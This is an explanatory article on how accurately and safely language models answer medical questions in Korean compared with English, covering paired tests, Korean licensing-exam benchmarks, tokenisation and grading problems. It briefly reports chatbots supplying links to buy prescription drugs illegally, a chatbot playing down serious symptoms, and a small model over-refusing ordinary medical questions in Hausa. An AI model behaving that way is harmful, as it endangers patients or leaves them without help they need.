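# Medical answers from language models in Korean and in English: accuracy, safety, translation and drug names

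## Medical questions in Korean and how a language gap is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer medical questions in Korean as readily as in English. But developers train them mostly on English text, and most tests of their medical accuracy and safety use English questions. A model can therefore give a good answer in English and a worse one in Korean. The usual measure is the *language gap*, the difference in percentage points between a model's scores on the same questions in English and in another language.

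Someone with a cold might type "타이레놀을 먹었는데 종합감기약도 같이 먹어도 되나요?" ("I've taken Tylenol. Can I take a combination cold medicine as well?"). A good answer explains that Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, that many combination cold medicines also contain acetaminophen, and that the two together can exceed the daily limit and damage the liver. It also tells the person to check the ingredients on the box or ask a pharmacist. The drug safety centre of Korea's pharmacists' association counted 283 side-effect reports on over-the-counter drugs from April to June 2026, many of them for cold medicines, according to 조 (2026) in *일반약 부작용 3개월간 283건* ("283 side effects from over-the-counter drugs in three months").

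The Korean and English answers could diverge at several points. The model has to read 타이레놀, a foreign brand name spelled by sound in Hangul, the Korean alphabet, and link it to the ingredient, which is even harder for brands sold only in Korea. It has to recall what cold medicines contain and work out that the two doses add up. If it translates along the way, information can be lost. The Korean sentence has no subject, so the person who took the Tylenol may be the writer or the writer's child, for whom the safe dose is much lower. The advice also has to fit Korean products and rules. Finally, the answers may differ in whether the model gives a warning, refers the user to a doctor, or refuses to answer.

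### Who asks

ChatGPT had 18.76 million monthly users in South Korea in October 2026, up 43.8% from a year earlier (Nam, 2026, *ChatGPT tops 18 million users in Korea*). In the government's 2025 internet survey, 44.5% of South Koreans had used generative AI, up 11.2 percentage points in a year, according to Digital Today. Both figures cover every kind of use, not only medical questions.

The Korea Consumer Agency surveyed 500 adults who had used AI in the past year to buy or take medicines or supplements. Because everyone in the sample had done this, the survey cannot show how common it is. The Korea Daily's *AI prescription drugs* (2026) reports that only 30.0% spoke to a doctor or pharmacist before buying, 26.6% delayed or skipped a hospital visit, and 22.0% (110 people) stopped or changed a prescription medicine without consulting a professional. Of those 110, 56 reported that their illness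 got worse or that they had an abnormal reaction. The results are self-reported, and without an English-speaking comparison group, the survey cannot show whether the language of the answers played a part.

*AI가 큰 병 아니래서 버텼는데* ("AI said it was nothing serious, so I held out"; 김, 2026), a newspaper feature made jointly with the agency, describes one such case. A man in his thirties who kept having stomach pain and diarrhoea asked a chatbot whether he should go to hospital. The reply made the symptoms sound fairly minor and recommended a medicine, which he bought. He got worse, and when he went to hospital the doctors found a serious condition.

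Some of the demand concerns mental health. In a Health Ministry survey, 68.8% of people who had used AI in the past month had used it for emotional purposes, including counselling, according to 서울신문's *퇴사도 이별도 'AI 처방전'* (2026) ("Quitting a job, breaking up: an 'AI prescription' for both").

Clinicians also put questions to language models. In an online survey in November 2025, 283 of 404 doctors of Korean medicine, the country's traditional system, said they used generative AI in their practice (70.0%). Their most common use was searching for literature and other information, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation Barriers in Korean Medicine Practice*. The organisers recruited by text message, and doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the percentage may be too high. A third way to reach a model is through software for health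 professionals. *Clinical accuracy and usability of a knowledge-grounded generative AI system* (Chae, Jeon and Lee, 2026) examines PhAI, an assistant that draws on a set of documents to help pharmacists review all the medicines a patient takes.

### Why the training text is mostly English

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous number of passages, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well. A token is a piece of text, often only part of a word. The model answers a question by producing one likely token after another. Later training on sample answers and ratings shapes how it follows instructions, when it adds a warning and what it refuses.

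A model may produce a medical fact more easily in reply to an English question than a Korean one if the fact occurs in thousands of English passages and only a handful of Korean ones, because the model has no separate store of medical facts to consult. Only testing can show how much carries over from English to Korean.

Developers collect most of this text from the web, where English is the most common language. In the 2023 and 2024 crawls of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers have used, a little under half the pages were in English and less than 1% were in Korean. English sources supplied over 92% of the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Most medical education is also in English, even in countries where most people speak another language, as Mohit Chandra, a researcher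 at the Georgia Institute of Technology, points out in Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages*.

Korean makes up less than 1% of the archive, but the archive is so large that this is still a great deal of text. Yang and colleagues class Korean, French and Japanese as high-resource languages, which have plentiful text and technical support, unlike Swahili or Yoruba. So findings from languages with very little training text can show what kinds of failure to look for in Korean, but not how large they will be.

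### Three meanings of safety

People use "safety" for at least three properties of a medical answer. The first is correctness, as when the reply about Tylenol identifies the shared ingredient. The second is giving a warning or referral when the case needs one, such as sending someone who has taken far too much acetaminophen to an emergency room even if they feel well. The third is refusing a harmful request, such as one for a way to buy prescription drugs illegally. Refusing the Tylenol question would be a failure, because the person has an ordinary problem and needs an answer.

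A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Korea Consumer Agency also inspected four services, and The Korea Daily reports that the major ones recommend consulting a professional when they answer health questions. But when the inspectors asked how to buy prescription drugs that Korea bars from online sale, ChatGPT and Perplexity supplied links in all three test queries, Claude in one and Gemini in none. ChatGPT and Perplexity also gave medical information based on symptoms alone, without checking age, underlying conditions or current medicines. Three queries are very few, but they show that a service that recommends seeing a doctor may still answer requests it should refuse.

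The evidence here on what happens when the language changes comes from outside Korean. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on matched questions in English and Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers, giving 2 for correct, 1 for partial, 0 for wrong or unintelligible, and −1 for actively harmful. The average score of the five small models, which can run on an ordinary computer, fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa. The score of the one frontier model, among the most capable available at the time, fell from 2.00 to 1.75.

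The small models failed in different ways. Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, typically failed in Hausa by refusing, and its correctness score fell from 1.83 to 0.67. A test that only counted refusals would have recorded this as greater caution. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 more often gave harmful answers. Oladimeji and colleagues mainly criticize earlier multilingual safety tests because most of them measure whether a model declines bad requests, and so miss a fluent, confident, wrong answer to a worried parent.

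The two raters agreed well on whether answers were correct (a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly on whether they were harmful (0.22). Nearly all of their 22 disagreements about harm concerned garbled or evasive replies to an emergency, where one rater counted the missing advice as harm and the other did not. In the original ratings, 38% of the small models' Hausa answers were rated harmful, compared with 5% of their English answers. The Hausa figure fell to 25% once the team had settled on a rule. These percentages are rough because the whole study had only 128 answers, but the drop in correctness is too large to be explained by differences in definition.

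### The paired test

If a model scores 90% on the American medical licensing exam and 84% on the Korean one, the six-point difference doesn't measure the language gap. The exams have different questions, of different difficulty, and test different laws, guidelines and drugs. Practice questions for the American exam are also widespread on the English-language web, so the model may have been trained on some of them. Any of these factors could produce the six-point difference or hide a larger language gap.

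The remedy is a *paired test*, which gives a model the same items in two languages and compares the answers item by item. A study of GPT-4 on Korean anaesthesiology questions used this design. Here is how the result might look for 100 questions (the numbers are invented):

| | Korean answer right | Korean answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **English answer right** | 80 | 10 |
| **English answer wrong** | 4 | 6 |

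The model scores 90% in English and 84% in Korean on 100 items. It gets 80 right in both languages, 6 wrong in both, 10 right only in English and 4 right only in Korean. The gap is therefore (10 − 4) / 100, or 6 percentage points, but the language changed the outcome on 14 items. Two models with the same gap can differ a lot in this count, which matters to patients because the language may change whether the answer to their own question is correct.

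Some answers would change even if the language stayed the same, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. A careful test therefore repeats each question within each language. Yang and colleagues gave 56 models 9,670 medical test items in each of 12 languages, including Korean, and ran everything five times, which produced more than 32 million responses. They also wrote the instructions in the language of the question, since English instructions around a Korean question would have tested a mixture of the two languages. On the datasets originally written in English, models scored significantly lower in most of the other languages, including high-resource ones, than in English.

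### What else can move the score

A paired test removes the difference between exams. It does not remove everything else.

A clumsy Korean translation of a question lowers the Korean score even if the model knows the medicine. To limit this, Yang and colleagues used software that picked out the medical terms and looked them up in a dictionary of about 350,000 translation pairs. One language model drafted the translation, and two further passes criticised and revised it. Medical experts then rated 300 samples in each of six languages, including Korean. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some bias from translation may remain. Even a single word can cause problems. In the Hausa study, one question about a traditional remedy used the Yoruba word *agbo*, and the models' replies showed signs of confusion over it.

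Models may also do better in the language in which a dataset was originally written. When Yang and colleagues used datasets written in Spanish and took Spanish as the reference, the differences among high-resource languages were notably smaller. English may lose some of its lead when it too is a translation, or models may do worse in Spanish than in English, so that other languages fall less far short of the reference. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

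When an American question is translated into Korean, its correct answer still reflects American practice, so a model can get it right without knowing anything about Korean practice. Oladimeji and colleagues avoided this problem by marking answers against Nigeria's national guidelines, which forbid chloroquine for falciparum malaria, the most dangerous form. A Korean equivalent would start with questions based on Korean guidelines and products, then translate them into English. Whichever country the questions come from, a paired test keeps the medical content the same in both languages to isolate the effect of language. Equal scores on American questions are therefore not evidence that a model's advice suits a patient in Korea.

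Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark in any language, but free-text answers need a judge. In the 2024 study that Scientific American described, the Georgia Tech team translated more than 2,000 health questions and had GPT-3.5 grade its own answers, with people checking a portion of the grades. The study found 10% of the English answers unacceptable, 20% of the Spanish, 23% of the Chinese and about 45% of the Hindi. If GPT-3.5 is also less accurate at grading Hindi than English, some of that difference comes from the grading. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem in a small free-text test of 30 items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria that physicians wrote. A language model marked the English answers and pairs of human experts marked the Korean ones, so the test can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the kind of marker.

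The age and size of the model may matter more than any of this. GPT-3.5 was already old in 2024, and its error rates are now out of date. Among the open-weight models that Yang and colleagues tested, which anyone can download and run locally, average accuracy over the 12 languages ranged from about 15% to about 75% and rose with size. MedGemma, Google's medical model, scored 42.00% with 4 billion parameters and 64.79% with 27 billion. The best proprietary model reached 77.25%. These averages include languages with very little training text, so they are not Korean scores, and the proprietary models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, they make it risky to assume that a language gap measured in one model holds for another. A hospital that runs a small model on its own machines to keep patient records on site needs a paired test of that model, since a good result for a frontier chatbot may not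 apply to it.

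## Exam questions asked in Korean and in English

Much of the evidence on medical answers in Korean comes from professional exams. Every question has one official answer, so the answers are easy to mark, and researchers can compare a model's results with those of people who took the same exam. But many of these studies use only the Korean questions, and only a few measure the language gap by asking the same questions in both languages.

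### The Korean licensing exams

*KorMedMCQA* (Kweon, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the largest Korean collection, with 7,469 multiple-choice questions from the official exams for doctors (2,489), pharmacists (1,817), nurses (1,751) and dentists (1,412) held between 2012 and 2024. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. The team left out nearly 1,000 questions that needed an image or video and about 100 that had more than one correct answer. They then tested 59 models on the exams from 2022 to 2024, showing each model five solved examples first.

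OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average score, 92.72%, compared with 77.05% for the average human examinee. The best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 78.86%. Only six of the 59 models beat the average examinee. Models generally did best on the nursing exam and worst on the dental exam, probably because their training text contains less dentistry. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

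Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 86.51% to 90.96%, GPT-4o's from 85.61% to 88.17% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 79.79% to 82.65%. On the dental exam, however, Gemini lost more than two points, while Claude gained about ten. Kweon and colleagues ran this comparison only in Korean, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps more in Korean than in English.

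A doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist and a dentist then reviewed 200 questions that at least two of these three models had got wrong even with step-by-step reasoning. They attributed 36% of the errors to missing clinical knowledge and 24% to faulty reasoning, where the model had the facts but overlooked a sign or failed to combine the findings. Another 34% came from not knowing Korean laws and regulations, which better reading of Korean alone would not fix. The remaining 6% came from mistakes in the question or the official answer. Each reviewer judged a separate set of 50 questions, so the review could not test whether two reviewers would classify the same errors in the same way.

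The pharmacist exam is the closest of the four to the Tylenol question. *Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Korean Pharmacist Licensing Examination* (Jin and Kim, 2024) used 960 questions from 2021 to 2023. GPT-4 answered 86.5% correctly and GPT-3.5 60.7%, while pharmacy students averaged between 70% and 74% on the full papers. On clinical and practical pharmacy, the part that covers drug treatment, GPT-4 scored between 81.5% and 88.4% depending on the year.

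Jin and Kim suggest that language may be one reason for GPT-3.5's weak results, but they did not give the models an English version of the questions, so their figures can't confirm this. The figures do show how quickly such results become outdated. OpenAI was offering both models in December 2023, yet GPT-3.5 scored 26 points lower than the other on the same Korean questions.

### Does an American exam predict the Korean result?

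Developers often report a score on MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam. If MedQA predicted Korean performance well, a Korean hospital could choose a model by its published MedQA score. Kweon and colleagues tested this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Scores on MedQA and the Korean exams had a correlation of 0.763. The Korean scores correlated about as strongly with IFEval (0.769), which tests whether a model follows instructions, and with MMLU-Pro (0.754), a broad academic test in English, although neither is a medical exam. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.928 with MMLU-Pro. A good MedQA score therefore mostly indicates a generally capable model, and such models tend to do better in Korean too.

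English exam scores are enough to rule out the weakest models for use in Korean, but not to choose between good ones. OpenAI's o1-mini scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MedQA (90.18% to 82.95%) but lower on the Korean exams (82.45% to 86.51%).

Kweon and colleagues conclude that the two exams represent distinct medical contexts. That is plausible, but some of the mismatch may come from how answers were scored. The team used pattern-matching software to pick out the chosen option, so a model that worded its answer in an unexpected way could lose the point. Such failures would change the models' ranking without any difference in medical knowledge. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.73% on the Korean nursing exam and 20.69% on the doctors' exam. The smaller Gemma 2 2B scored 13.33% on the doctors' exam, which is worse than guessing and rarely results from ignorance alone.

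The scores are even harder to interpret than their order. Most models scored higher on MedQA than on the Korean exams, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the Korean exams. The exams share no questions, so these differences don't measure a performance gap between the languages.

One comparison in the study suggests that at least some of the model SOLAR's wrong answers in Korean came from its weak Korean rather than from gaps in its medical knowledge. EEVE is a version of SOLAR with extra training on Korean text that was not specifically medical. It scored 54.94% on the Korean exams, compared with SOLAR's 48.85%, while its MedQA score was one point lower than SOLAR's.

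### The anaesthesiology test, item by item

The clearest paired test in Korean is now two years old. In *Performance of ChatGPT in the In-Training Examination for Anesthesiology and Pain Medicine*, Yoon, Oh and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 questions from the exams that Korean anaesthesiology residents sat between 2018 and 2022, first in the original Korean and then in English. They excluded questions with images or diagrams, which left 398. GPT-4 answered 270 correctly in Korean (67.8%) and 300 in English (75.4%).

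These are the counts behind the two scores:

| | Korean answer right | Korean answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English answer right** | 244 | 56 | 300 |
| **English answer wrong** | 26 | 72 | 98 |
| **Total** | 270 | 128 | 398 |

GPT-4 got 56 questions right only in English (14.1%) and 26 right only in Korean (6.5%), so the gap is (56 − 26) / 398, or 7.5 percentage points. (Subtracting the rounded percentages gives 7.6.)

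Could a gap of this size be luck? McNemar's test answers this using only the 82 questions on which the two versions disagree. If language made no difference, each of these would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like the toss of a coin, and the expected split would be 41 to 41. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(56 − 26)² / (56 + 26) = 900 / 82 ≈ 11.0

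If language made no difference, a value this large would occur only about once in a thousand tries, consistent with the P value of 0.001 that Yoon and colleagues report. Their 95% confidence interval for the gap is 3.1 to 11.9 points. Scores were higher in English in all five exam years, by 3.4 to 12.9 points, but with only 72 to 88 questions a year, the difference was statistically significant in just one year.

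Yoon and colleagues asked each question only once per language, so 82 is probably too high a count of the questions on which language decided the result. Random changes from one try to the next would add roughly equally to both sides, though, so they can't easily explain a split of 56 to 26. GPT-4 also gave matching answers less often than one would expect from its scores. It picked the same option in both languages on 289 questions (72.6%), and 45 of those shared answers were wrong.

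The other weak point is that GPT-4 translated the questions itself. Two of the researchers checked the English questions and judged all of them accurate, but GPT-4 might still have used phrasing that suits it particularly well or tidied up awkward sentences. Either would make the gap between the languages look larger than it is. However, GPT-4 evidently understood the Korean well enough to translate 398 specialist questions accurately. This makes it less likely that it lost most of its points by misreading the Korean, and more likely that it lost them when recalling or applying the facts.

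In Korean, GPT-4 did better on questions that required several steps, such as working out a diagnosis or a calculation (77.0%), than on those that mainly required remembering a fact (64.2%). Yoon and colleagues don't report these scores separately for English, so the difference may reflect which questions were easier.

CLOVA X, a model from the Korean company Naver, was trained mainly on Korean text but scored about the same as GPT-3.5. It answered 148 questions correctly (37.2%), and GPT-3.5 answered 150. In 2023, a model's general ability mattered more than the share of Korean in its training text.

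### A smaller test in transfusion medicine

*Comparative evaluation of six large language models in transfusion medicine* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) also used both languages. The researchers translated 23 questions from the doctors' exam and 67 from the exam for medical technologists into English, then tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1, Gemini 1.5 and CLOVA X. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored above the researchers' 75% threshold on both exams in both languages. GPT-3.5 did reasonably well in English but markedly worse in Korean.

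This suggests that the gap depends on the model, but the test is too small to measure it precisely. On a 23-question exam, each question is worth more than four percentage points. A model that got all 23 right in English and 18 right in Korean would pass the threshold in both languages despite a gap of 22 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also compared the languages with chi-square tests, which in their usual form treat the Korean and English answers as answers to unrelated questions. McNemar's test, which pairs the two answers to each question, would have made better use of so few items.

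### Strong and weak models on the same questions

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but Yang and colleagues tested newer models on GlobMed-Bench, their 12-language benchmark, and published the scores for each language. One of its datasets, MedExpQA, has 125 questions from the Spanish exam for resident doctors, so the Korean and English versions are both translations. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

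| Model | English (%) | Korean (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 88.16 | 84.96 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.48 | 80.96 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 79.68 | 73.60 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.68 | 78.72 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.72 | 64.16 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.64 | 66.56 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 74.08 | 58.88 | 15.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.96 | 33.60 | 19.4 |
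| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.64 | 30.24 | 38.4 |

These models are all open-weight, and their English scores don't reliably predict their Korean scores. Llama 3.1 8B scores almost 16 points higher than Gemma 3 4B in English but three points lower in Korean, where Llama does only moderately better than guessing.

For the best proprietary models of 2025, the gap on these questions was close to zero. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.8% in English and 87.2% in Korean in one run, 85.6% and 88.0% in another, and 86.4% in both languages in a third. GPT-5 also scored higher in English in some runs and in Korean in another. With 125 questions, a difference of 1.6 points is two questions. However, the small proprietary model GPT-4o-mini scored 10 to 16 points lower in Korean than in English in the same three runs, so using a hosted model from a large company doesn't guarantee similar accuracy in both languages.

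Reasoning reduced the gap between Qwen3-14B's English and Korean scores from 15.2 to 6.1 points, because its Korean score rose far more than its English score. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a wider gap than the earlier V3, scoring higher in English but slightly lower in Korean. R1's Korean scores varied a lot from run to run, so the size of its gap is uncertain, but reasoning doesn't narrow the gap in every model.

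Every model in the table also scored lower in Korean than in any of the other seven high-resource languages tested, including Japanese, Chinese and German. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 88.00% in Japanese, slightly higher than in English, and nine points lower in Korean.

Part of this may come from the translations. Yang and colleagues chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the translator after comparing several systems, including Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4o, and later replaced it with Claude Sonnet 4. Medical experts rated the Korean translations 4.69 out of 5 for accuracy, 4.50 for fluency and 4.77 for completeness. These scores are high, but they are the lowest among the four well-resourced languages the experts rated (the others were French, German and Japanese). Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the models tested, and it may have had an advantage in understanding Korean questions it had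 translated itself.

The instructions also differed slightly. The English prompt tells the model to answer only with "X", where X is the correct letter. The Korean prompt says, roughly, that if the answer is "X" the model should reply only with "X", without explaining that X stands for a letter. A strong model will interpret this correctly, but a weak one might not, and would then lose points for a reason unrelated to medicine.

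Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 38 points. GPT-5 was given the same Korean questions and instructions and scored almost as well as it did in English, so the Korean questions still contained the information needed to answer them. But the smallest models may cope worst with clumsy wording, so their gaps are best read as rough figures.

Another dataset in the benchmark shows that the gap also depends on the task. In MedNLI, which was written in English, a model reads two clinical sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash had lost only a few points in Korean on the exam questions, but on MedNLI it scored 83.27% in English and 69.44% in Korean in the first run, with similar results in later ones. It also scored only about 70% in French and German, so it would be a mistake to report the drop as a weakness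 in Korean. The drop came from leaving the original language, perhaps because translation blurs the fine distinctions on which this task depends.

Yang and colleagues mark many of the differences between languages as statistically significant. Their test compares the averages of repeated runs on the same questions, so a significant result means the difference would probably appear again if someone reran those questions. It doesn't mean the difference is large, or that it would be the same on another exam.

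### The gap in 2026

The evidence for models released in 2026 is less direct. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 93 on the Korean part of its multilingual index, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 92. These scores show that the strongest models of early 2026 could work through difficult questions in Korean. However, the index covers general reasoning rather than medicine, and Korean scores alone don't measure the gap between Korean and English.

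Wizwand's *Medical Knowledge on KorMedMCQA*, a web page that collects benchmark scores, lists January 2026 results for open-weight models on the Korean licensing questions. Solar Open, a model from the Korean company Upstage, scored 84.4. GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of similar size, scored 80.5, and gpt-oss-120B appears twice, with 76.3 and 75.8. Solar Open's score is more than five points above that of the best open-weight model of 2024 and just below GPT-4o's score that year without step-by-step reasoning. The test conditions may have differed, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

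In the earlier table, gpt-oss-120B scored 85% on translated questions in Korean, only 3.2 points lower than in English. On questions written for Korean professionals it scored about 76%, roughly the level of the average examinee. The exams differ in difficulty, so the nine-point difference is not a precise measure, but it is what one would expect of a model that handles the Korean language well and knows less about Korean practice. Solar Open's eight-point lead over a slightly larger model is also consistent with this explanation.

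The most reasonable estimate of the gap between Korean and English scores on multiple-choice medical questions is zero to three points for today's frontier models. This is an extrapolation from the best models of 2025, and it assumes that their successors have not become worse in Korean. Confirming it would require a paired test on new Korean questions. Small open-weight models commonly had gaps of 10 points or more in 2025, and newer scores do not show that these gaps have disappeared.

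### What multiple-choice scores hide

A model's training data may already include the questions. Kweon and colleagues collected them from PDFs that the exam institute had already released, and a developer's web crawler could have picked up the same files. Since the dataset was published, the whole set has also been available to download with its answers. The team saw no immediate risk of this problem, because theirs was the first public dataset of Korean healthcare exams, but they planned to add new questions every year to guard against it.

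Leaked questions can distort the gap between Korean and English scores in either direction. A model that has memorised the Korean originals gets an inflated Korean score, which hides part of the gap, while a memorised American exam makes the gap look bigger. The anaesthesiology questions are less likely to have leaked, because only members of the Korean anaesthesiology society can open the full texts on its website.

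As a model approaches 100% in both languages, the gap between its scores has to shrink, whatever happens on harder questions. Faulty questions make this worse, since a model may lose points on them however much it knows. Counting errors instead of correct answers helps a little, and the number of wrong answers is what matters for a patient. In the anaesthesiology test, GPT-4 made 98 errors in English and 128 in Korean, or 31% more. On the 125 translated questions, gpt-oss-120B had an error rate of 11.84% in English and 15.04% in Korean, or 27% more. The gap was 7.5 points in the first test and 3.2 in the second, but the relative increase in errors was similar. The 27% figure rests on a difference of about four questions, so it could easily have been quite different.

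Most of these studies also removed every question with an image. The later *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,534 Korean questions with 2,043 images, including X-rays, CT scans and heart tracings. About 30% of the questions require the model to combine several images. This fills one gap in the Korean tests, but the questions still come from the same kind of exam.

The exam score does not measure harm. Each wrong answer lowers it by one point, whether the error would delay a recovery by a day or kill the patient. Two models can both score 85% in Korean while one makes its mistakes on biochemistry and the other on drug doses. The score also excludes the explanation, so a model can get credit for choosing the right letter for a bad reason, and a patient who reads the full answer might act on that reason.

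Finally, an exam question gives the model the patient's age, the relevant history and five possible answers, one of which is right. The person who asks about Tylenol and a cold medicine supplies none of this. The model's answer has to account for the missing details of who took the medicine and how much, and mention liver damage even though the question didn't. An exam version would list "risk of acetaminophen overdose" as one of the five options, and a model could pick it even if it couldn't raise the warning unprompted.

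## How a model reads, recalls and reasons in Korean

A lower exam score in Korean doesn't show whether the model failed at reading the question, recalling the facts or reasoning from them. The remedy depends on which step failed. Translating the question may help a model that misreads Korean, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Researchers infer the three steps of reading, recalling and reasoning by changing one thing, such as the language of the question, and checking whether the answer changes. The steps are not separate parts of the program.

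### Reading: how Hangul becomes tokens

Before a model processes a question, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary from character sequences that are common in a sample of text, so a mostly English sample produces a mostly English vocabulary.

Tokenisers differ between models, but one might cut "acetaminophen" into three tokens, *acet*, *amin* and *ophen*, and its Hangul spelling, 아세트아미노펜, into seven, one per syllable. Pieces like *acet* and *ophen* occur mainly in chemical names. The Korean pieces, such as 아 and 미, also occur in thousands of everyday words, so the model has to combine all seven before it has any indication that the word is a drug name.

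Hangul letters combine into syllable blocks. There are 11,172 possible blocks (19 initial consonants × 21 vowels × 28 endings, counting no final consonant as an ending). Many tokenisers split a block into bytes, the units in which computers store text, if their vocabulary lacks it. A Hangul block takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so in the worst case the seven blocks of 아세트아미노펜 (acetaminophen) become 21 tokens.

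In practice, modern models do much better than that. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that Qwen3-14B uses an average of 4.31 tokens for a four-syllable Korean expression, and that 22.4% of the expressions need more than four. These were general expressions, and rarer medical terms may split into more tokens. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean open model, found that Korean tokens make up a very small share of the vocabularies of the LLaMA and GPT models.

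A bigger Korean vocabulary helps only a little. The *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025), on a small Korean model, says that after about 19,000 Korean tokens were added to one of OpenAI's vocabularies, each token covered 12.6% more Korean text. That cuts the number of tokens by about 11%.

None of these three reports measured medical accuracy. Extra tokens make an answer slower and more expensive, but they don't remove information, since every syllable is still there. GPT-4 scored lower in Korean even on anaesthesiology questions that it had translated accurately, so the language gap shouldn't be attributed to tokens alone.

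### One concept, several spellings

Korean often has several words for the same medical concept. A kidney is 콩팥 in native Korean and 신장 in Sino-Korean, the large part of the vocabulary that comes from Chinese roots, and a doctor may write "kidney" in English. 신장 can also mean a person's height. An injection is usually 주사, but it can also appear as "injection" or as 인젝션, the English word spelled by sound. A model has to learn which words mean the same thing, including the brand names of drugs.

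Korean hospital records mix Korean and English within a sentence. A typical line, invented here, is "어제부터 fever, N/V로 내원", which means that the patient came in with fever, nausea and vomiting since yesterday. The grammar is Korean and the symptoms are in English. *BioBridge* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used ten years of notes like this from the paediatrics department of a Korean university hospital. Most of the English words were clinically significant, and many were abbreviations, such as C/S/R for cough, sputum and rhinorrhoea (a runny nose). BT meant body temperature in these notes, but elsewhere it can mean bleeding time.

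The team wanted software that could tell emergencies from other visits. They spelled out the abbreviations, put a marker before each stretch of Korean or English and added information about the English terms from a model trained on medical text. The markers and added information improved the main accuracy measures by less than 1% over the same kind of model without them. The models were of an older type that sorts text rather than writing it, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots. It suggests that a model trained on mixed-script notes can handle them without markers showing which words are in which language.

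A model without such training may lose more. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) rewrote difficult English fact questions as mixtures of English and another language, including Korean. Scores fell by about 11% on average across 11 models. GPT-4.1 went from 40.1 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale, and gpt-oss-120B from 28.3 to 22.2.

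The model gpt-oss-120B also scored higher when the mixed sentences kept English grammar (24.1) than when they kept the other language's grammar (21.1). Native speakers found the second kind more natural, and Korean doctors write this way. But these averages cover all the languages in the test, and the questions were not medical. The test also compared mixed sentences with pure English, while a comparison with pure Korean would be more useful to a Korean hospital. An English term in a Korean note might well help a model that learned medicine in English.

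### When the grader can't read both scripts

Terms with several correct spellings are a problem for graders as well as models. *When Multiple Scripts Matter* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the problem can be. It introduces MultiClin, a speech recognition test in which models transcribe Korean consultations. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the reference transcript.

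If a doctor says "brace", a transcript might contain either "brace" or 브레이스. Both record the sound correctly, but a grader whose reference has only the English spelling counts 브레이스 as an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a word error rate of 28.28% under that rule, and 15.78% on the same transcripts when the grader accepted both spellings. Nearly all of the change came from medical terms rather than numbers or units.

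The strict rule also hid differences between models. Under it, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Whisper v3 Turbo, an open model, had similar character error rates, 24.2% and 26.7%. With both spellings allowed, the rates were 4.9% and 8.6%. Even then, the smallest model, Qwen3 ASR 0.6B, got about 80% of words wrong, so strict grading doesn't explain most of its errors.

The 12.5-point drop is probably larger than it would be in a real clinic, because the test's design fills the conversations with words that have two spellings. Seo and colleagues started from 1,487 English dialogues, of which 316 remained after filtering. GPT-5.2 translated the dialogues and synthetic voices read them aloud. Although two reviewers with nursing backgrounds checked the text, the medical terms stayed in English or became loanwords, so the test uses 인젝션 ("injection") where most Koreans would say 주사.

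Seo and colleagues also trained a Whisper model on transcripts with different shares of the terms in Hangul. The word error rate was 17.5% when all of the terms were in Hangul, 48.5% when half were, and 54.4% when none were. They conclude that inconsistent spelling makes the model less accurate. That may explain the high error rate with half the terms in Hangul, but not the even higher rate with none, since the spelling was then consistent. The test set was only a tenth of the dialogues, so the exact pattern might differ in a larger test.

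Grading written answers by matching strings can also make the language gap look bigger than it is. If the key contains "acetaminophen" and the model writes 아세트아미노펜, a crude grader will mark the correct Korean answer wrong, an error it would not make in English.

### Recall: a fact that surfaces in only one language

A model that reads a question correctly may still fail to produce a fact in Korean that it would have produced in English. The best Korean evidence comes from general knowledge rather than medicine. For *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) collected 938 short questions about Korean culture, each with one definite answer, and later translated them into English. The models had to write their own answers and could reply "I don't know".

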